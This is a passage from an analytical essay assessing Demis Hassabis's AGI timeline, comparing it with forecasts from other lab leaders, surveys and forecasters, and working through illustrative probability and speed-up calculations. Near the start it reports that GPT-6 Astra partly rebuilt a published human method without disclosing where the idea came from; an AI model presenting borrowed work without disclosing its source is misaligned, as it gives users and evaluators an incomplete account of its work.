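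The training data of two newer models probably included the human method. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding it, without disclosing where the idea came from, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and stopped after some bad results. Neither fully solved the task, so the models had trouble implementing a good idea as well as coming up with one.

The human method is a useful refinement and a much smaller advance than the Transformer, so a model that can't find it is unlikely to find the next Transformer alone. But this was a single test, and it compared the model's work with a published success. Most human researchers who tried to invent a training method with the same computing budget wouldn't match that either.

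AI does better inside the companies, where it works alongside people. It has advanced furthest in coding. Import AI (2026) reported in May that Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-Bench, a standard test of software engineering, which is about as high as the test's flaws allow. OpenAI's agents succeed at an estimated 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involve writing the code that runs finished models for users.

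The finding most relevant to Hassabis's claim is that AI may now be contributing research ideas. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the researchers OpenAI interviewed credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One of them had "no confidence" that the human edge in ideas would last. These are anecdotes from people who build the product, and others complained about the agents' research judgment. Still, if Codex did contribute to the central ideas of a leading model, it is doing more than Epoch's test would suggest.

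METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, provides a limited outside check on Anthropic. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks looking at internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, and the estimate falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Faster progress on well-defined tasks also doesn't necessarily mean that new ideas arrive faster, although researchers who can test more ideas will presumably find the good ones sooner.

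### A long list and a short forecast

Hassabis says one or two breakthroughs are missing, but his list has at least four items, not counting the consistency and invention that his definition of AGI requires. On the podcast he also named a reliable sense of how confident a system should be in its answers. Researchers have worked on several of these problems for decades. It seems odd to think that so much is missing and still expect AGI within five years, let alone two or three.

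Hassabis may be counting ideas, and a single idea can supply several abilities, as the Transformer did for translation, summarising, coding and conversation. A safe way of updating a model's weights from experience would provide continual learning and much of long-term memory, and would reduce reliance on the context window. A better world model would help with planning, because a player with a better model of the game has to search less. Hassabis told Patel in 2024 that a brute-force chess program might look at millions of possible moves for each decision, AlphaZero at tens of thousands of positions, and a human grandmaster at a few hundred.

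This sorts most of the list into two groups, which roughly matches his estimate of one or two missing breakthroughs. The grouping may be too neat, because consistency and invention don't obviously follow from either advance, and a single item could need several breakthroughs.

Even if two advances would be enough, they have to arrive in time. A rough illustration of the odds, which is not Hassabis's method, assumes that such advances arrive at random at a steady average rate. It counts AlphaGo in 2016, the Transformer in 2017 and reasoning models in 2024, which makes three advances in the nine years from 2016 to 2024. If the average number expected in a period is *m*, the chance of none is e^(−*m*) and the chance of exactly one is *m* × e^(−*m*). Over five years *m* is 5 × 3/9, or about 1.67, so the chance of none is about 19% and the chance of exactly one is about 31%. That leaves about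 an 81% chance of at least one and a 50% chance of at least two. The table adds a slower rate and a shorter period.

| Average rate | Period | At least one | At least two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three in nine years | Five years | 81% | 50% |
| One in five years | Five years | 63% | 26% |
| Three in nine years | Three years | 63% | 26% |
| One in five years | Three years | 45% | 12% |

The choice of rate matters a lot, and people will disagree about what counts as an advance. Someone who regards reasoning models as a clever combination of old ideas would count two advances in those nine years. Starting the count in the year of AlphaGo also slightly overstates the rate. The example doesn't account for rising research effort, from people and now from AI, which should bring advances sooner unless the remaining ones are harder to find.

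The calculation also leaves out the time needed to build on an advance. If that now takes two years, an advance has to arrive in the first three years of a five-year forecast to matter. At the faster rate, the chance of one advance arriving in time then drops to 63%, and the chance of two drops to 26%. Someone who thought AGI equally likely to need one advance or two would put the odds of reaching it within five years at about 45%, close to the even chance by 2030 that Hassabis gave in 2025.

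His October forecast of two to three years is much harder to reach this way. If building takes two years, at most one year is left for the missing advance to appear, and the chance of even one in that year is about 28%. Hassabis must therefore think that research has become much faster, that scaling will achieve more than he used to expect, or that the laboratories already have the missing pieces in some early form. His growing confidence in May that the industry had found the right technical path fits the last explanation. He has not publicly named an advance that would justify the shorter forecast, and 24matins still reported in October that Google DeepMind had several technical limits to overcome.

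## How does his forecast compare with those of other leaders and forecasters?

In 2025 Hassabis was among the more cautious heads of leading AI laboratories. His October 2026 forecast removes most of the difference between him and the others, but they are often predicting something different from what he is. The table shows what each forecaster means, with groups outside the laboratories at the bottom.

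| Forecaster | Date | What the forecast is about | Years implied | Latest revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | Oct 2026 | All the cognitive capabilities of the human mind | 2028–2029 | Was around 2030 in May |
| Shane Legg | Dec 2025 | "Minimal AGI": the cognitive tasks people can typically do | 50% by 2028 | Same date since 2009 |
| Sam Altman | Sept 2026 | Calls AGI poorly defined | None | In Jan 2025 expected AGI by Jan 2029 |
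| Greg Brockman | Sept 2026 | AGI, with no fixed test | Already here | Used to expect one big moment |
| Dario Amodei | Jan 2026 | AI better than humans at everything | 2027–2028, perhaps a little later | Was 2026 or 2027 |
| Elon Musk | Jan 2026 | AI smarter than any one human | 2026 or 2027 | Was the end of 2025 |
| Yann LeCun | 2026 | Human-level AI, by a route other than language models | No fixed date | None |
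| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 50% by 2047 | Was 2060 in 2022 |
| Metaculus users | Early 2026 | One system passes four set tests | Early 2030s | Moves daily |
| AI Futures Project | Feb 2026 | Full automation of coding, then superintelligence | Late 2027 to mid-2029 | Faster pace since July |

### One word, several targets

Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and is its chief AGI scientist. Since 2009, he has put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50%. On DeepMind's podcast in December 2025, he kept the date and said it referred to "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the cognitive things people can typically do. He expects "full AGI", which would also be capable of exceptional human feats, some years later.

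Hassabis's standard for AGI includes abilities like Einstein's and Mozart's, so it is much closer to Legg's full AGI than to Legg's lower standard. In 2025 Legg forecast 2028 for the lower standard and Hassabis forecast 2030 for the higher one, so they may have agreed almost entirely about how fast the technology was moving. That interpretation hasn't worked since October, because Hassabis now expects the higher standard to be met in 2028 or 2029, about when Legg expects the lower one. Either Hassabis has become more optimistic than Legg or he is using a looser standard than he used to, though he hasn't announced a new definition.

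Hassabis and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, differ mostly over the definition of AGI. At the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, Brockman more or less announced AGI. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he said, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. According to Fortune (2026), he had once expected AGI to come in one big moment but now thought it had come in bits and pieces. In an interview with the investment firm a16z, he again said AGI had arrived, according to Sina's *OpenAI联合创始人布罗克曼：人类已迈入通用人工智能时代* (2026).

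His colleagues used the word differently that same week. An OpenAI executive said the company was 80% of the way to AGI and expected an internal system by the end of the year, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI*. Altman, the chief executive, had just said on a podcast that AGI was "a very poorly defined term" and an "irrelevant marketing term". These quotes come from *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post from an account named "hermes-bot", so the exact wording may not be accurate. But they are consistent with his wish, months earlier, that everyone would agree AGI had already arrived.

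OpenAI's founding charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Fortune paraphrases this as "all" such work, which is far harder. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, gives a vaguer definition, AI that is "generally smarter than humans". Astra might meet that definition but would struggle to meet the charter's, given Epoch AI's finding that a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of office work it produced. Information Age reported that other AI experts also questioned Brockman's claim that AGI has arrived.

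The term "AGI" used to have legal force because it triggered provisions in OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft. When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman said this no longer applied and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) concludes that AGI has become a marketing term and that OpenAI loses nothing by using it.

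Brockman and Hassabis were both talking about models that already existed or soon would. They may disagree a little about how good Astra is, but most of the difference between "now" and "two to three years" comes from their different standards for what counts as AGI.

### Amodei's loop and Hassabis's experiments

Differing definitions explain much less of the gap between Hassabis and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Early in 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all tasks by 2026 or 2027. In Paris that February, he described a model that could do everything a human can, at the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields. That standard is about as demanding as Hassabis's, except that Hassabis sometimes includes robotics.

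At Davos in January 2026, the moderator of a discussion between Hassabis and Amodei asked Amodei whether he stood by the date he had forecast. According to the World Economic Forum transcript, Amodei said he didn't think it would turn out to be "that far off", and later gave an estimate of one to two years, "maybe a little longer".

Amodei argued that models good at coding and AI research help build the next model, which is better at both, so each generation arrives sooner. Some engineers at Anthropic had already stopped writing code and only edited what the model wrote. He thought models might be six to 12 months from doing most or all of a software engineer's job from end to end. He accepted that AI could not speed up some parts of model development, including chip manufacturing and the time it takes to train a model.

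Hassabis agreed that AI would automate coding and mathematics sooner, because a computer can check the answers. In natural science, someone may have to make the compound or run the experiment to find out whether a prediction is right. He also repeated that models can't yet pose the questions themselves. He thought that fully automating the work in some fields might itself require AGI.

The parts of a project that AI doesn't speed up limit how much faster the whole project can go. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the project's time by a factor *s*, the whole project goes 1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*) times as fast. A ten-month AI project might involve six months of coding and analysis and four months of waiting for chips and training runs. If AI did the coding and analysis ten times as fast, the project would take 4.6 months, a speed-up of about 2.2. Even if that work took no time, the project would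 still take four months. A ten-month chemistry project with eight months of laboratory work would take 8.2 months if AI did the rest ten times as fast.

AI research is more like the first project because its experiments run on computers. Amodei's loop can therefore run quickly even if chemistry stays slow, so Hassabis's point about experiments is a weaker objection to the loop than it appears. It is a stronger objection to the idea that the loop will produce AGI. A coding model can practise on thousands of checked answers an hour, while a chemist whose experiment takes a week gets about fifty results a year. A system trained on such fast feedback might be excellent at software but poor at judging a new theory of matter. Hassabis's doubt about asking questions applies directly to the loop, because researchers have to choose what to try next.

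Amodei thought his disagreement with Hassabis "ultimately comes down to how fast you close the loop on coding", which he expected to happen between July 2026 and January 2027. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, but in October OpenAI's agents were failing more than half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks. It therefore looks premature to say that AI can do the work "end to end", at least at OpenAI.

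Hassabis said a slightly slower pace than even his own forecast might be good for society. Amodei, who expected AGI sooner, answered, "I prefer your timelines." When the moderator told Amodei he could just slow down, Amodei said that rival countries were building the same technology at a similar pace and that nobody could easily enforce an agreement with them. He argued that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the contest would be between him and Hassabis, and they could work that out.

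The middle of Amodei's Davos range is the summer of 2027. At the time, Hassabis gave even odds of AGI by 2030, roughly three years later. With Hassabis's October forecast, the gap is under two years, entirely because he changed his estimate.

### Musk's deadline and LeCun's other route

Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, said at the same Davos meeting that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of 2026, and would be by 2027 at the latest. In 2024 he had predicted the same thing for the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger (2026), an anonymous website that grades public predictions, marks that earlier prediction as missed. The new prediction also looks doubtful if "smarter" means smarter at everything. AI has outdone every living mathematician on some famous problems this year, but it still falls short of Epoch's standard for ordinary office work.

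Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, disagrees with all of them about how to reach AGI. He thinks no amount of scaling will take large language models to human-level intelligence. He left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist to found AMI Labs, which is working on an alternative. His guesses about timing have ranged from several years to a decade or more, because he thinks the main designs still have to be worked out.

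LeCun and Hassabis are both enthusiastic about world models, but they want to build them differently. DeepMind's Genie generates the scene itself, frame by frame. LeCun's preferred design, called JEPA, predicts an abstract description of what will happen next and leaves out unpredictable details. A driver passing a tree, for example, needs to know that the tree will stay put, not how each leaf will move. LeCun considers it wasteful to train a model to generate such details. Hassabis thinks that generating a realistic world shows some understanding, and he expects to combine world models with language models.

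That difference greatly affects the expected date of AGI. If Hassabis is right, nearly everything the laboratories have built is progress towards AGI and a better world model is one more component, but if LeCun is right, much of that work is progress towards something else. Language models' mathematical results in 2026 count against LeCun's stronger claims that they can't reason, although they reveal little about the physical world, where his case is better. Hassabis could also be right that language models are a key component and still be wrong about two to three years.

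Hassabis and LeCun also disagree about whether general intelligence exists. In December 2025 LeCun argued that it doesn't, since human minds are specialised for the problems people happen to face. Hassabis replied publicly that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. A brain can learn a vast range of things without being the best possible learner of everything.

### Forecasters outside the laboratories

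Academic researchers have given much later dates. A 2023 survey of 2,778 of them asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that science continued without disruption. The median answer was a 50% chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods. The respondents also gave a 10% chance by 2027.

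The same survey asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and the median date for a 50% chance was 2116, 69 years later than for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply. The two dates should be close, since a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. Most respondents evidently had no settled date in mind, and the wording of the question made a bigger difference than any disagreement among laboratory leaders. The review also warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field, and that nobody has a track record at predicting AGI.

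The median forecast in expert surveys has not become steadily earlier. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) describes a survey, cited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014, in which the median expert expected human-level AI around 2040 to 2050. The 2023 median was still in that range, after nine more years of progress.

The next round surveyed over 1,000 researchers in December 2024. The median answer for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof 21 months after the survey. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a larger survey, of over 4,000 researchers, which asked what worried them most about AI but did not ask for dates.

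The forecasting website Metaculus asks when someone will first devise, test and publicly announce a general AI system. A single system has to pass a long, adversarial Turing test, assemble a model car from instructions, and score highly on a broad exam and a programming test. At the start of 2026, the median forecast was in the early 2030s. The model car makes this standard harder to meet than most definitions of AGI in one respect, as the robotics requirement does in Hassabis's definition, but the system doesn't have to produce a new theory of physics.

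The earliest detailed forecast from outside the laboratories is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI fully automates coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two of the scenario's authors, found that progress on quantifiable measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which would move those events to between late 2027 and mid-2029. In July they raised the estimate to about 75%. Before allowing for AI's help with research, they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay progress. Hassabis's latest range falls largely inside theirs, which would have been surprising when he was forecasting five to ten years.

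### Who has been wrong, and in which direction?

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of forecasts against what happened. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were the main group that overestimated it, and only slightly.

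Todd himself underestimated how fast AI would improve. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed that by July. Most forecasters were right, though, to expect no large effects on economic output or employment yet.

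These scores are for forecasts of benchmarks and revenue. Nobody can score an AGI forecast until the date passes, and even then people would have to agree on whether AGI had arrived. FrontierMath also measures what models are best at, so a forecaster could badly underestimate progress on it and still be right about when models will overcome their weaknesses.

Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders predict within six months tends to happen in six to 18 months, or one to three times as long. Applied to Hassabis's two to three years, the rule gives two to nine years, or late 2028 to late 2035, which covers almost all of the range he gave in 2025. Amodei's one to two years becomes one to six, ending in early 2032. The rule comes from short-range predictions and may not carry over to AGI, but it helps explain the Ledger's harsher record, in which only one of five settled forecasts came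 true. One of the misses was Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, which a grader with a fixed deadline marks as wrong even if it was mostly early.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think an arrival date gives too little information about what will follow. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace that people and organisations set. For example, AI may find promising drugs faster, but clinical trials take years, so patients will benefit sooner only if people also speed up testing. They accuse many AI chief executives of assuming that superintelligence will remove such obstacles.

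Two of the three had earlier set out their position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which counts even electricity and the internet as "normal". Hassabis rejected that label outright at Davos, but he accepted some of the same limits in his remarks about slow experiments and robot hardware. Amodei did too in his forecast for jobs. He expected AI to surpass humans at everything in one to two years, but said the loss of half of entry-level office jobs could take up to five because employers and workers need time to adjust. The objection from Kapoor and colleagues is therefore strongest against people who assume that AGI's effects will come as soon as AGI does. It gives little reason to change the forecast date for AGI itself, apart from their finding that agents do far worse on open-ended research than on tasks a program can check.

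### Do laboratory leaders gain from short forecasts?

Leaders of AI companies have an incentive to forecast AGI soon, because it helps them raise money, hire and get ministers to listen. Amodei was raising money when he spoke at Davos, and his case for stopping chip sales to China is more urgent if AGI is one to two years away. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) acknowledged that AI companies praising AI's benefits can come across as propagandists, and wrote that too much "talking your book" was bad for the soul.

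Hassabis forecast AGI in five to ten years while his rivals were naming dates within two to four. This is awkward for the theory that short forecasts are simply good for business, because he would have been passing up the benefit. But he also had less incentive to give a short forecast. Google's advertising pays for DeepMind, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had to keep persuading investors. Google was also widely seen as behind in early 2025, so it had something to gain from saying that the race was long. His caution is therefore some evidence of sincerity, but not much.

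Legg provides better evidence that a short forecast can come before the company. He chose 2028 when he had no company to promote. People who believe AGI is near are more likely to found or join AI laboratories, so their forecasts would be short even if everyone was honest. This selection still biases the forecasts that come from laboratories.

Leaders also see models months before release and know which experiments are working, and Todd's scores suggest this inside knowledge is of some use. Many of their employees also think AI is advancing fast. In July 2026, 1,171 people at leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research and asks the US government to help develop ways of slowing it down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a signatory, later wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd",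 according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

A warning about a product's power can also be read as an advertisement for it, but that explanation fits Jacob Coxon less well. He resigned in September from Anthropic, one of the companies that would supposedly profit from such warnings, saying that it and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Critics of short forecasts have interests too, most obviously LeCun, whose company depends on language models falling short.

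Hassabis had stopped running Google DeepMind when he made his shortest forecast, but he still has commercial reasons to sound optimistic. He works for Alphabet, and Isomorphic Labs raises money from outside investors. He had most of those reasons in 2025, when his forecasts were longer, so they do little to explain why he shortened them.
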